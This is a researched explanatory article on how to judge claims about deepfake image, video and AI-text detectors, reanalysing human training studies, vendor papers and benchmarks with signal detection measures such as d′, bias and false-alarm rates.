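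Sensitivity rose by a statistically significant 0.36. The criterion also moved 0.12 toward "AI-generated", but this shift was not statistically significant. With only 32 people, the data are compatible with a shift of about 0.3 in that direction, so they don't rule out that the analysts became more suspicious. The analysts did get better at telling the images apart, but practice alone could explain the gain because the study had no group that judged both sets without training.

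The paper's headline results are less sound. It reports that training raised accuracy by 9 percentage points overall and by 14 points on real images, and concludes that the benefit came mainly from fewer false alarms. These figures come from the difference between the two groups' improvements, which doesn't measure training. Let *a* and *b* be the accuracy on sets A and B without training, and let *t* be the effect of training. Then

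improvement of the group that saw A first = (*b* + *t*) − *a*

improvement of the group that saw B first = (*a* + *t*) − *b*

Subtracting the first improvement from the second cancels the effect of training and leaves 2(*a* − *b*), twice the difference in difficulty between the two sets. Averaging the two improvements gives *t*, the training effect the researchers wanted.

Calculated that way from the paper's own coefficients, accuracy rose by about 5.5 points overall, 8 on AI images and 3 on real ones. The hit rate rose from about 77.5% to 85.5%, and the false alarm rate fell from about 36% to 33%. Those rates give a change in d′ of 0.38 and in c of −0.11, close to the reported values, because the paper's signal detection analysis did average over the two groups. The corrected figures still show a gain in sensitivity, but they contradict the claim that training helped mainly with real images.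 The paper's estimate of a 40-point gain on portraits relies on the same faulty subtraction.

The size of the improvement also matters for the analysts' work. The likelihood ratio of an "AI" answer rose from about 2.2 to 2.6. If 2% of the images they see were AI-generated, the share of their "AI" answers that were correct would rise from about 4% to 5%. Training might be more valuable if AI images were common or if analysts used their impressions only to choose which files to investigate.

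#### Training on the overall look of a face

Flaws such as extra teeth may disappear from newer generators. In *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces*, Dawel, George and colleagues (2026) therefore directed people's attention to six general qualities: symmetry, proportion, attractiveness, expressiveness, distinctiveness and memorability. Macdonald (2026), in *How to spot an AI-generated face, according to science*, explains that generators combine patterns from many photographs, so the faces they produce tend toward the average. These faces look more symmetrical, proportional and attractive than real ones, and less expressive, distinctive and memorable. Untrained people often take symmetry and attractiveness as signs of a real person, which would explain why their d′ can be negative.

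All 45 participants improved, and average accuracy nearly doubled. A control study in which people took the test twice ruled out practice as the explanation. The University of Victoria's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in battle against deepfake fraud* reports that the results replicated with new participants in Canada.

This rise could reflect better discrimination or greater suspicion, depending on what "accuracy" covers. If the test had equal numbers of real and AI faces and the figure includes both, suspicion alone can't explain the result. An average that nearly doubles to anything short of perfect must have started at about 50% or lower, and nobody with a d′ of zero or less can score above 50% on such a test by changing their criterion. If the figure covers only AI faces, it is a hit rate, and greater suspicion could account for part of the rise, as it did for the ordinary viewers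 in Gray and colleagues' experiment. Hit and false-alarm rates from before and after the training would distinguish better discrimination from greater suspicion.

The Australian National University's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud* (2026) reports that the faces came from StyleGAN and calls them "some of the most convincing fakes available". StyleGAN is an old family of generators, but people in other tests have recognised portraits from much newer models as fake more easily. The researchers did not yet know whether the training works on faces from other generators. Someone using a current generator can ask for a plain, lopsided face with a strong expression, which a person trained to look for symmetry might be more likely to accept as real.

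It is also unclear how long the benefit of training lasts. In the July 2026 announcement, the researchers said they were still working on ways to make it last. None of the experiments that Somoray and colleagues reviewed included a follow-up. To support a claim that training prepares people to detect fakes at work, a trained group and an untrained group should take the same test some weeks after the training. The test should contain both authentic and synthetic items. Some of the synthetic items should come from a generator that the course did not cover, and some of the authentic faces should be unusually symmetrical or attractive.

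## Judging claims about deepfake detectors

*Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (Miyachi and Uys, 2026) explains in detail how one commercial detector calculates its score. Both authors work for BitMind, the company that makes the detector.

The image detector combines four neural networks that were first trained on large collections of ordinary pictures. BitMind then trained them on labelled real and synthetic images. For each new image, every network produces one number for "real" and one for "fake". The detector takes a weighted average across the four networks and converts it into a score between 0 and 1. By default, it labels an image fake if the score is above 0.5. The video detectors work similarly on a small sample of frames, with extra components that compare the frames over time.

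A detector score of 0.65 usually doesn't mean there is a 65% probability that the item is fake. In a collection of suspicious files from 2024, about 87% of the items that BitMind's detectors scored at around 0.65 were fake. That share would change with the proportion of fakes in the collection, even if the detectors stayed the same.

A detector can also miss many fakes at its default threshold even when its scores separate fakes from real images well. In one test, the program LaMa had filled in part of each fake image. BitMind's detector almost always scored these images higher than real ones, with an AUC of 0.98, but it caught only 41% of them because most of their scores were below the default threshold of 0.5. A lower threshold would have caught many more, but to choose it, a user would have to know in advance that the fakes were of this kind.

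### From laboratory collections to circulating deepfakes

Developers have mostly tested detectors on collections built in the laboratory, often by running a few face-swapping programs on clear videos of faces. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) instead uses files that people came across online. The main source was TrueMedia.org, a non-profit website where journalists, fact-checkers and later the general public could submit suspicious media. The benchmark has 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, in 52 languages.

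Chandra and colleagues ran three freely available detectors for each medium and compared the results with those from the tests in the detectors' original papers. They also tested 22 commercial models from seven companies. The table gives the average AUC for the free detectors and the range for the three best commercial ones.

| Medium | Free detectors, original tests | Free detectors, Deepfake-Eval-2024 | Top three commercial detectors, Deepfake-Eval-2024 |
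|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.64 to 0.79 |
| Audio | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.90 to 0.93 |
| Images | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.88 to 0.90 |

The paper reports that the AUC of the free detectors fell by 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images, though its individual results give only 41% for video. All these percentages understate the decline, because an AUC of 0.5 is chance. A detector that drops from 0.97 to 0.54 has lost more than nine tenths of its advantage over guessing. One of the image detectors flagged 99.9% of the fakes and 99% of the real images as fake, but was still 63% accurate because 61% of the images were fake.

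The weakness came largely from the detectors' training data. After Chandra and colleagues retrained them on 60% of the benchmark, the best AUC on the remaining 40% was 0.82 for video and 0.92 for audio. Even the retrained audio detectors did worse on clips with background music, which is common in deepfakes, and missed more of the fakes that had it.

The test of commercial detectors was unusually good in one respect, because the companies had not seen the files. But their contracts required anonymity, so a buyer can't find out which product scored the AUC of 0.79 on video. Paying for a detector doesn't guarantee a better one, since the third-best commercial video detector scored 0.64, about the same as the best free one at 0.63.

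The ground truth is less certain than in a laboratory test. Seven people determined which files were fake by looking for the original source or a published fact-check. When they found neither, they could label an image fake if it had at least three typical signs of AI, such as waxy skin or merged fingers. They excluded anything they couldn't settle, so a convincing fake with no traceable source would have dropped out of the test, which may make the detectors look better than they are.

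For some audio clips, the labellers chose "fake" only if at least two commercial detectors gave that result and there was another reason for suspicion. Commercial detectors' high scores on audio are therefore hard to interpret, because detectors of the same kind were used to label some of the clips. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge this problem.

They also conclude that no commercial detector matched human forensic analysts, whose accuracy they estimate at 90% or higher. They based that figure on how often two labellers agreed, but the labellers had searched the web for originals, so it doesn't show how well anyone can judge these files from their content alone.

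A smaller benchmark of political deepfakes gave broadly similar results for free detectors. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Fit for Purpose?*, collected 232 images and 173 videos that had circulated on social media between 2018 and September 2025, including genuine ones that people had accused of being fake. Journalists or fact-checkers had verified each one. The best detector from a university or government had an AUC of 0.75 on images and 0.74 on videos. If the scores for real and fake items follow bell curves of equal width, and the threshold is midway between them, this corresponds to being right about two thirds of the time on a test with equal numbers of each. Paid detectors generally did better, but simple edits to the files could still defeat them.

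### A vendor's claims

BitMind claims that its detector matches the best commercial rival in Deepfake-Eval-2024 on images and exceeds it on video. Miyachi and Uys support this with AUCs of 0.915 against 0.90 for images, and 0.822 against 0.79 for video. To their credit, they also report hit rates at 1% false alarms, which look much less impressive on this benchmark than on others:

| Test material | AUC | Hit rate at 1% false alarms |
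|---|---|---|
| GenImage, a laboratory collection | 0.9999 | 99.9% |
| WildRF, images from Reddit, Twitter and Facebook | 0.997 to 0.999 | 96% to 99% |
| Deepfake-Eval-2024, images | 0.915 | 58% |
| Deepfake-Eval-2024, videos | 0.822 | 24% |

If 2% of videos were fake and the video detector were set to a 1% false positive rate, only about a third of the videos it flagged would be fake. The threshold for that rate also depends on about four clips, because the test included only 429 authentic ones.

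The contrast between WildRF and Deepfake-Eval-2024 is surprising, since both contain images from social media. One likely reason is that people often submitted files to TrueMedia.org because they couldn't tell whether the files were real, so the site collected difficult cases. Another is that a detector may have learned from images much like those in WildRF, although Miyachi and Uys checked that collection for direct overlap with their training data. A claim that a detector works "in the wild" therefore gives little indication of how difficult the test was unless the researchers explain how they found the files.

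BitMind's detectors have a higher AUC than its rival's on both images and video, but the rival's mostly do better at the thresholds that matter in practice. The rival's image detector caught 71% of the fakes, and 99% of the images it flagged were fake. With 1,208 fake and 767 real images, this implies a false-alarm rate of about 1%, though rounding allows anything from 0.6% to 1.7%. BitMind's image detector caught 58% of the fakes at a 1% false-alarm rate, so it is probably less useful to someone who wants few false accusations. On video, BitMind's accuracy at its default threshold was 73% and the rival's was 78%.

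Even this comparison favours BitMind in some ways. Chandra and colleagues tested the rivals' versions from December 2024, whereas BitMind's version dates from April 2026, so its developers had 16 more months to collect examples of older fakes. BitMind's video results also come from only 814 clips, 40% of the benchmark, while Chandra and colleagues ran the leading commercial models on all of it. Miyachi and Uys describe checks for overlap between BitMind's training data and several other benchmarks, but not for Deepfake-Eval-2024.

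The paper does well against the forensic standards on separate error rates, dates and version numbers. Its main weakness is independence, because BitMind ran the tests itself. *How Effective Are Publicly Accessible Deepfake Detection Tools?* (Rettinger, Beaumont and colleagues, 2026) is an outside comparison of open-source and free-to-use tools. Miyachi and Uys say that it included BitMind's detector and found low hit rates in practice, and their own low-false-alarm results are consistent with this. A buyer could also test the detector on a few hundred private files, since BitMind says that its public service ran the same version when the paper was published.

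### Sharing, scanning and re-photographing

Images lose detail as people share them, and a detector may depend on the detail that is lost. In *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured this with RRDataset, which contains 10,000 real and 10,000 AI-generated images. They sent every image two to six times through services such as WhatsApp, WeChat and X. Separately, they printed, displayed or projected each image and then scanned or photographed the result.

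The study tested 17 specialised detectors, 10 general AI models and 192 people. The people judged smaller samples of the images, showing either everyday scenes or sensitive subjects such as war, disasters and politics. Each cell below gives the hit rate, the false-alarm rate and, in brackets, the d′ calculated from them.

| Judge | Original image | After sharing | After scanning or re-photographing |
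|---|---|---|---|
| DRCT-ConvB (detector) | 94%, 4% (3.21) | 93%, 5% (3.12) | 64%, 4% (2.14) |
| SAFE (detector) | 98%, 12% (3.30) | 0.9%, 1.2% (−0.10) | 2.3%, 1.2% (0.27) |
| AIDE (detector) | 79%, 21% (1.61) | 75%, 21% (1.46) | 76%, 17% (1.67) |
| GPT-4o (general model) | 96%, 7% (3.24) | 79%, 10% (2.10) | 69%, 23% (1.24) |
| People, everyday scenes | 65%, 18% (1.28) | 47%, 28% (0.49) | 42%, 17% (0.77) |
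| People, sensitive subjects | 46%, 16% (0.91) | 23%, 21% (0.08) | 29%, 35% (−0.16) |

SAFE had the highest d′ in the table on the original images. After the images were shared, it labeled almost everything real and could no longer distinguish real images from synthetic ones. Its accuracy on real images therefore rose by more than 10 points, and a vendor who quoted only that figure could present the failure as an improvement. AIDE was much weaker on the originals but hardly changed after sharing. A newsroom that receives most of its pictures through messaging apps would be far better off with AIDE, even though SAFE does better on original files.

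DRCT-ConvB still performed well on images that had been shared, but its hit rate fell by almost a third when Li and colleagues scanned or re-photographed the images. Part of that loss comes from the threshold, because c rose from about +0.1 to +0.7. At the same d′ of 2.14, a neutral threshold would have raised accuracy on a balanced test from 80% to about 86%. The rest of the loss comes from poorer discrimination.

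Bias also affects the ranking of general models. On original images, Gemini 1.5 Pro was 67% accurate and AIDE 79%, but their d′ values were nearly equal, at about 1.65 and 1.61. Gemini detected only 36% of the fakes because it was strongly biased toward labeling images "real".

The specialised detectors had an advantage because Li and colleagues had further trained nearly all of them on part of RRDataset. GPT-4o had no such training, but across all three conditions it was more accurate than 16 of the 17 detectors. The detectors would probably be less accurate on a completely unfamiliar collection.

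After the first round, the participants saw two labelled examples of each condition and judged more images. For people looking at sensitive subjects, d′ rose from 0.08 to 0.70 on shared images and from −0.16 to 0.82 on scanned or re-photographed ones. Their false-alarm rates also fell, especially on scanned or re-photographed images, so they hadn't simply become more suspicious. Li and colleagues attribute the improvement to the examples, but the participants had also practised on 120 images, and no control group did both rounds without the examples.

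When asked which answer they preferred if unsure, 89% of participants in the sensitive-subjects group chose "AI-generated". Li and colleagues call this a crisis of trust. But in the first round the same participants called only about 28% of the images AI-generated, although half were, which suggests they leaned towards calling images real. Asking people how suspicious they are therefore can't replace measuring c.

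### General AI models and people on the same portraits

*Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* provides the closest comparison between people and general models. The researchers started with 70 real photographs from FFHQ, a public collection of faces. In July 2025, they had ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3 each describe every portrait and create a new image from that description. They set aside four people's portraits for practice, which left 66 real and 132 AI-generated images.

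In the human test, 1,667 adults saw four labelled examples and then judged 20 portraits each, half of them real. Nineteen general AI models also saw four labelled examples, then judged all 198 remaining images one at a time. The researchers tested 14 of the models in June 2026 and the five newer ones in July. To match the human test, they used balanced accuracy, which is the average of accuracy on real images and accuracy on AI-generated images.

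The June models at best matched adults in their 20s and 30s, but two of the July models outperformed that age group. Some of the rates and lower d′ values in the table were calculated from the paper's other results. The study doesn't give separate hit and false-alarm rates for each age group.

| Judge | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Balanced accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87% | 1.5% | 92.8% | 3.13 | +0.44 |
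| Claude Fable 5 | 100% | 22.7% | 88.6% | 3.41 | −0.97 |
| Adults in their 20s | – | – | 88.5% | 2.33 | about 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 79% | 4.5% | 87.1% | 2.42 | +0.42 |
| Adults in their 60s | – | – | 65.9% | 0.87 | about 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96% | 68% | 64.0% | 1.27 | −1.10 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 18% | 1.5% | 58.3% | 1.11 | +1.45 |

Claude Opus 4.8 caught more fakes than GPT-5.6 Sol, but only because it called 87% of all the portraits AI-generated. Llama 4 Maverick had almost the same sensitivity as Opus but was just as strongly biased toward calling portraits real. With a neutral threshold, Opus would score about 74% and Llama about 71%.

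#### How good was Claude Fable 5?

Claude Fable 5 caught all 132 fakes and flagged 15 of the 66 real photographs. With the log-linear correction, which the researchers used, the rates are:

hit rate = 132.5 / 133 = 99.6%

false-alarm rate = 15.5 / 67 = 23.1%

These rates have z values of 2.67 and −0.73, which give a d′ of 3.41 and a c of −0.97. If the bell curves have equal width, an unbiased observer with that d′ would have a balanced accuracy of Φ(3.41/2), or about 96%. Fable 5 scored 88.6%, no better than the average adult in their 20s, because it answered "AI" too often.

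The d′ is less certain than the study's 95% confidence interval of 3.10 to 3.75 suggests. The researchers estimated the interval by resampling the portraits, but every AI portrait was a hit, so every new sample also had a perfect hit rate. By the rule of three, 132 hits without a miss are compatible with a true hit rate as low as 97.7%, which would lower d′ to about 2.7 and the unbiased score from 96% to about 91%. The portraits also come in pairs based on the same person, which adds some uncertainty. Fable 5 would still be more sensitive than the average young adult, but a simple change of instructions wouldn't necessarily raise its score to 96%.

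A participant who judged all 20 portraits correctly would have a corrected d′ of 3.38, so no participant could have equalled Fable 5's 3.41. The correction limited the models less because they judged more images. The averages support the claim that the best models have overtaken the typical young adult, but they don't show that the models have overtaken the best people.

The spread of human scores suggests that some people are better at this test than GPT-5.6 Sol. Scores among people in their 20s had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. In a test of 20 portraits, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 7 points. Because variances add, this implies that true ability also has a standard deviation of about 7 points. If ability roughly follows a bell curve, about a quarter of people in their 20s are better at the test than the model.

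#### Changing verdicts

The researchers repeated the test five times with different labelled examples. On average, a model changed its verdict at least once on 26% of the images across the six runs. Any two runs disagreed less often. For the four models that the researchers examined more closely, two runs disagreed on 7% to 14% of images when the examples differed, and on 1.5% to 12% when the instructions were identical. Much of the instability in the OpenAI models among these four was therefore random.

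GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 92.1% over the five extra runs but fell to 84.5% in one of them. Claude Fable 5 was the most consistent model, changing its verdict on only 11% of images. It averaged 91.9% in the extra runs, and the 88.6% in the table was its worst result. If it still caught nearly every fake in those runs, it must have flagged about 16% of the real photographs instead of 23%. It does lean strongly toward "AI", but the value c = −0.97 comes from only one set of examples.

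The models also had to give a reason for each answer, but these reasons are poor evidence that the answers are correct. The models mentioned overly smooth skin in about half of their explanations. Answers with that explanation were 24 points more accurate than average on AI-generated portraits and 78 points less accurate on real photographs. Models that answered "AI" mostly described the skin as too smooth, whether or not the portrait was fake. An editor who finds an explanation persuasive should still ask for the model's error rates.

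#### Limits of the portrait study

The test used only one kind of image, made by two generators that were already a year old when the newest models were tested. The models may not perform the same on a war photograph or a video call.

The test images may also have been in the models' training data. FFHQ is public, and the AI-generated portraits had been online since August 2025, in a form that revealed which images were fake. Any model trained after that date may have seen them. The researchers note that such contamination would inflate the models' scores, and say this would strengthen their conclusion. That is true only of their finding that models remain biased and unstable. Inflated scores would weaken the finding that models now distinguish real from fake portraits better than young adults do.

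Half of the images in each person's test were real, and the scoring used the same balance for the models. If only 2% of portraits were AI-generated, about 8% of those Fable 5 flagged would actually be AI-generated. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the figure would be about 54%, but that estimate depends on a single false alarm among 66 photographs. The upper bound on Sol's false-alarm rate is about 7%, and at that rate only 20% of its flags would be right. A further run with maximum reasoning effort produced no false alarms, but the upper bound was still about 4.5%. The study used too few real photographs to establish whether Sol is suitable for screening millions of profile pictures, which would take thousands.

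### Why people win some comparisons and machines win others

In *Is this real?*, Pehlivanoglu and colleagues (2026) found that machines did better than people on still images of faces, but people did better on videos. In *Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos*, Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian (2026) also found that people did better on videos. They trained 32 kinds of academic detector on three collections, producing 95 working versions, and recruited 200 people to judge 60 videos each.

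Half of the participants saw videos from DF40, a standard benchmark with clear, mostly frontal faces from YouTube. The other half saw CharadesDF, for which volunteers had filmed themselves at home doing things like drinking coffee or opening a closet. The researchers then swapped the volunteers' faces with publicly available software. The averages were as follows:

| Judge | DF40: accuracy | DF40: AUC | CharadesDF: accuracy | CharadesDF: AUC |
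|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual people | 74% | 0.82 | 78% | 0.85 |
| Individual detectors | 61% | 0.69 | 54% | 0.58 |

Badly placed thresholds don't fully explain the difference, because it also appears in AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold. People mostly erred by accepting fakes, while the detectors mostly erred by flagging authentic videos. The home videos have unsteady framing, poor light and partly hidden faces, and none of the three training collections was designed to represent such conditions. People are used to home videos, so an awkward camera angle is less likely to look suspicious to them.

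But people choose individual detectors, which may perform much better or worse than the average of all 95. On DF40, the standard deviation of detector accuracy was 14 points, so a detector one standard deviation above the average would be slightly more accurate than a typical person. The human advantage could disappear if the comparison used only the best detectors. On the home videos, the standard deviation was only 4 points. Even a detector three standard deviations above the average would score about 67%, well below the human average, so the finding that people outperform detectors on home videos is much more secure.

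Whether people or models scored higher in the portrait study depends on which models are counted. Its headline concerns the two best of 19 models. If the researchers had averaged all 19, as Postiglione and colleagues did with detectors, people would have scored higher. Based on the published results, the models averaged no more than about 81%, compared with 85% for the adults.

Averaging people's judgments favors people in a comparison with detectors. In the study by Hasan and colleagues, viewers beat the detectors, but each viewer verdict averaged the judgments of about 17 people, because each of the 271 participants judged only 20 of the 320 clips. To test whether one viewer can beat one detector, it would be fairer to score each person separately.

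These studies also tested different kinds of machine. The video studies in which people did better tested academic detectors, most of them trained on older collections of face swaps. The portrait study tested general models from mid-2026, and GPT-4o outperformed people under every condition in RRDataset. Postiglione and colleagues did not test current general models, so their study does not show that people would beat those models on home videos. The portrait results do not show that such models would beat people on video either.

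No audio comparison here is matched closely enough to show whether people or machines detect deepfakes better. The best commercial detectors in Deepfake-Eval-2024 had a higher AUC than individual listeners in earlier research, but a slightly lower AUC than the combined judgments of many listeners. The detectors and listeners were tested on different recordings, and commercial detectors had helped label some of the recordings in Deepfake-Eval-2024.

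Since people and detectors tend to make different mistakes, Postiglione and colleagues also combined their judgments. About six people rated each video, and the researchers averaged their ratings, giving more weight to people who were accurate on the other videos. They averaged the detectors' ratings in the same way, then averaged the two results.

| Combination | DF40: accuracy | CharadesDF: accuracy |
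|---|---|---|
| People | 89.0% | 92.8% |
| Detectors | 86.9% | 60.7% |
| People and detectors | 94.1% | 92.4% |

Adding detector scores to human ratings helped on the clear videos from DF40 but not on the home videos, although the paper's title recommends the combination for low-to-medium quality videos. On the home videos, it only reduced the share of confident mistakes, from 1.0% to zero. That is weak evidence of better judgement, because averaging a confident human rating with a machine score near the middle of the scale makes any verdict less confident, including a correct one.

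For the home videos, most of the benefit came from asking several people. A newsroom could do that without buying software, but to weight people's answers by their accuracy, the editor would first have to test the staff on videos with known answers.

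## Judging claims about AI-text detectors

In January 2023, OpenAI published a free tool for recognising AI-written text. In OpenAI's own test, it caught 26% of the AI-written texts and wrongly flagged 9% of the human ones. Those rates give a d′ of 0.70 and a c of +0.99, so the tool distinguished the two poorly and was strongly biased toward labelling text as human. A flag multiplied the odds that a text was AI-written by less than three. OpenAI withdrew the tool that July because of its low accuracy.

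The same year, Liang and colleagues reported in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* that seven detectors wrongly flagged as AI-generated an average of about 61% of 91 essays written for the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. The same detectors correctly classified nearly all the essays in a set by American eighth-graders. Many detectors of the time relied on perplexity, which measures how improbable a text's words are according to a language model. AI models tend to produce probable words, but so do people with a limited vocabulary. When Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the false-alarm rate fell to about 12%. The TOEFL sample was small and came from a single Chinese education forum, but the gap is too large to be an accident of sampling.

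In April 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused Workado of misleading customers by advertising its AI-text detector as 98% accurate. According to the FTC, Workado sold the detector for general writing although its model suited only academic text, and independent testers measured 53% accuracy on general text. The final order, issued that August, bars Workado from making such claims without reliable evidence. Both percentages are overall accuracies, so neither shows how often the detector labeled human writing as AI-generated. If the test was balanced and the detector unbiased, 53% accuracy corresponds to a d′ of only 0.15.

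### Almost no false alarms

The best text detectors have become much better since then. The strongest evidence comes from *Frontier models need only one text*, which Atrey Desai and colleagues posted on 1 December 2026. They ran trained detectors, including Pangram 4.1, on 36,427 documents from 24 public datasets of essays, peer reviews, news, fiction and other writing. They also gave each document to ten general AI models with fixed instructions and no web access.

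| Judge | Hit rate, fully AI text | False-alarm rate, all 11,689 human texts | False-alarm rate, 9,687 human texts left after exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram 4.1 | 96.7% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 97.3% | 0.3% | 0.01% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98.6% | 0.7% | 0.10% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 98.9% | 1.0% | 0.10% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 93.4% | 3.2% | 2.15% |

Pangram had no false alarms in the last column, so by the rule of three, the upper 95% bound on its false-alarm rate is about 0.03%, or one text in 3,200. Gemini 4 Carbon had one false alarm, which gives a bound of about 0.05%. The test therefore can't show which of the two has the lower false-alarm rate. Even if Pangram's rate were at its upper bound, a Pangram flag would multiply the odds of AI authorship by about 3,000, roughly a thousand times as much as a flag from OpenAI's 2023 tool.

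General models have only recently become good at judging who wrote a piece of prose. On a smaller sample of 860 documents, average accuracy was 55% for GPT-4o (2024), 75% for GPT-5.2 (December 2025) and 94% for Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026). DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, whose weights anyone can download, still wrongly flags about one human text in 50 as AI-written, so anyone claiming that "AI can now detect AI" needs to say which model they mean.

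The corpus also includes 657 essays by people learning English, whose writing was often wrongly flagged by the detectors of 2023. The exclusions should not have removed these essays, since they are in English, and in that case Pangram flagged none of them. This puts the upper bound on the false positive rate for such writers at about 0.5%, far below the 61% for the 2023 detectors. The bound is still 15 times the one for the whole collection because it relies on far fewer texts.

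### What the exclusions removed

Desai and colleagues left 2,002 human texts out of the headline false-alarm rates. They excluded everything that was not in English, because they suspected that some of it was machine-translated. They also removed doubtful web pages, such as old snippets to which someone had later attached an AI-written summary. These exclusions are reasonable. Machine-translated text isn't clearly human, and when the true false-alarm rate is very low, a few wrong labels can account for most of the false alarms counted.

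But the exclusions also removed most of the errors. The rates in the table imply that GPT-6.1 Sol flagged about 117 of the 11,689 human texts, but only about 10 of the 9,687 that remained. The excluded 17% of human texts therefore accounted for about nine tenths of its false alarms. Pangram's rounded rate implies between 6 and 17 flags, all of them on excluded texts, or 0.3% to 0.9% of those texts. Some of these flags may have been correct. The result supports a claim about verified English text, but not that Pangram almost never flags human writing, whatever the language.

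Sol's results show how much a false-alarm rate can depend on the choice of human texts. With the final instructions, its rate was 3.3% on about 5,500 documents that the researchers had used to compare different wordings, 1.0% on the full corpus and 0.1% after the exclusions. A company could truthfully quote any of these figures. A reader who wants to know what to expect in a particular school or newsroom needs the figure from the texts most like those written there.

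The 0.03% bound also assumes that the 9,687 texts are independent. Some authors contributed several passages, and the datasets may share sources, so the effective sample size is smaller.

### Pangram as the answer key

Bradley Emi, one of the study's twelve authors, works for Pangram Labs, which also gave the researchers credits to use its detector. Another author works for Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini. These ties don't invalidate the measurements, and the finding that cheaper general models match Pangram is not in Pangram's interest. But a false-alarm rate of zero does benefit the company, and the study does not meet the forensic standard that whoever runs a test should have no stake in the result.

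Pangram's role is a more serious problem in one follow-up test. Most of the 24 datasets are public, so the general models might have seen them during training. To check this, Desai and colleagues collected 1,000 American news articles and opinion pieces published on 10 and 11 November 2026, after the release of every model in the test. Nobody knew whether people or AI had written these articles, so they used Pangram's verdicts as the ground truth. Pangram labelled 188 articles AI and 812 human.

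| Judge | Share of Pangram's 188 "AI" articles flagged | Share of Pangram's 812 "human" articles flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 95.2% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 78.2% | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77.1% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75.0% | 20.6% |

These percentages measure agreement with Pangram. Carbon did not flag 41 of the 188 articles that Pangram labelled AI. If Pangram was right about all 41, Carbon's hit rate on fresh news was only 78%, far below its 97% on the benchmarks. If Carbon was right about them instead, Pangram wrongly flagged 41 of 853 human articles, or 4.8%. Fable 5.2's results give some support to Pangram, because it flagged all but 9 of the 188 articles and so must have flagged at least 32 of the disputed 41. But Fable 5.2 and Pangram could both be wrong about the same articles, and articles that mix human and AI writing may explain much of the disagreement.

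Another check gives better evidence against contamination. It used 200 stories that people published, or that the researchers obtained in other ways, after the two tested models were trained. Claude Opus 5.5 was right about the prose in 98.7% of cases, compared with 99.2% for the fiction in the main corpus. The general models' scores therefore do not seem to come from memory. But to measure false alarms on new writing, researchers will have to watch people write or commission work from writers whose drafts they can inspect.

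### When a person writes and AI edits

For 8,539 documents in the corpus, a person supplied the ideas and an AI model wrote, rewrote or polished the prose. The benchmarks count all of these as AI prose, however light the editing. In the most lightly edited version in one dataset, the AI model changed a median of 2% of the words. Pangram has no score on these documents because its threshold for calling a text AI-assisted is higher.

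The three leading general models in the first table flagged 81% to 83% of the edited documents, a success by the benchmarks' definition. A teacher who allows students to use AI to correct their grammar would count many of those flags as false alarms. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) distinguish these two ways of classifying light editing and argue that the resulting rates can't be compared as if they were ordinary error rates.

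The larger corpus includes 300 unedited abstracts of academic papers and 1,307 that an AI model had revised. Suppose a detector flags every revised abstract and no unedited one. If any AI revision makes an abstract count as AI-written, the detector has made no errors. If an abstract still counts as human-written because a person wrote the original, the detector has wrongly flagged 1,307 of 1,607 human abstracts, a false-alarm rate of 81%. Further testing cannot settle which assessment is right, because that depends on what the school or journal forbids.

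In two cases from August 2026, people published detector scores for writing that had been edited with AI. *No One Has Run the AI Studies* (Saunders, 2026) recounts that the Harvard economist Ricardo Hausmann used AI to shorten an essay for the *Financial Times*, which forbids AI in the writing process. A political scientist then posted a Pangram scan that put the essay above 70% AI. A student newspaper published a score of 33% for an opinion piece by the Berkeley mathematician Zvezdelina Stankova, who had used AI to edit it, as her publisher allowed.

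Both writers had used AI, so neither scan was a simple false alarm. But only Hausmann had broken a rule, and the scores could not have shown that. A score of 33% is an estimate that about a third of the text is AI-written, not a 33% chance that AI wrote the piece. A detector could classify every passage with complete confidence and still give that score.

Edited text also makes d′ a poor summary of these results. Carbon's hit rate is 91.8% for fully AI and AI-edited documents combined, with one false alarm in 9,687. If the scores for human and AI texts followed bell curves of equal width, d′ would be about 5.0 and the hit rate would be 99.6% at a 1% false-alarm rate. The measured hit rate at that false-alarm rate is 94.6%. Allowing about a hundred times as many false alarms therefore catches fewer than three more AI texts in a hundred, probably because many of the missed texts are still almost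 entirely human. Hit rates for each degree of editing would be more useful than a single measure of sensitivity.

### Other evaluations

Two groups with no apparent tie to a detector company tested commercial products in 2025 and 2026. The Becker Friedman Institute's *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025) summarises a study by the economists Jabarian and Imas, who compared GPTZero, Originality.ai, Pangram and a free detector based on the language model RoBERTa. Their 1,992 passages cover six everyday genres, including résumés and restaurant reviews, with AI versions from four models that were new at the time. They propose that an institution decide how many false accusations it will tolerate, then compare how much AI text each detector misses within that limit.

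Jabarian and Imas also report false alarms for each genre, which can show differences that an average would hide. But dividing the passages by genre makes each sample smaller. If the passages are spread evenly, there are at most 332 human ones per genre, and even with no false alarms on 332 texts, the upper bound on the false-alarm rate is 0.9%.

In July 2026, Lee published a test of three commercial detectors for the research group Epoch AI. The human texts were 495 passages from 99 established writers, all published before 2022. Lee then had three AI models write texts from either a short request, such as for a story about a lost dog, or five passages by one of the writers with instructions to imitate their style.

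| Detector | False alarms (of 495) | Misses, short request (of 297) | Misses, imitated style (of 297) | Misses, imitated scientific writing (of 99) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram 3.3.2 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 25 |
| GPTZero | 0 | 2 | 32 | 24 |
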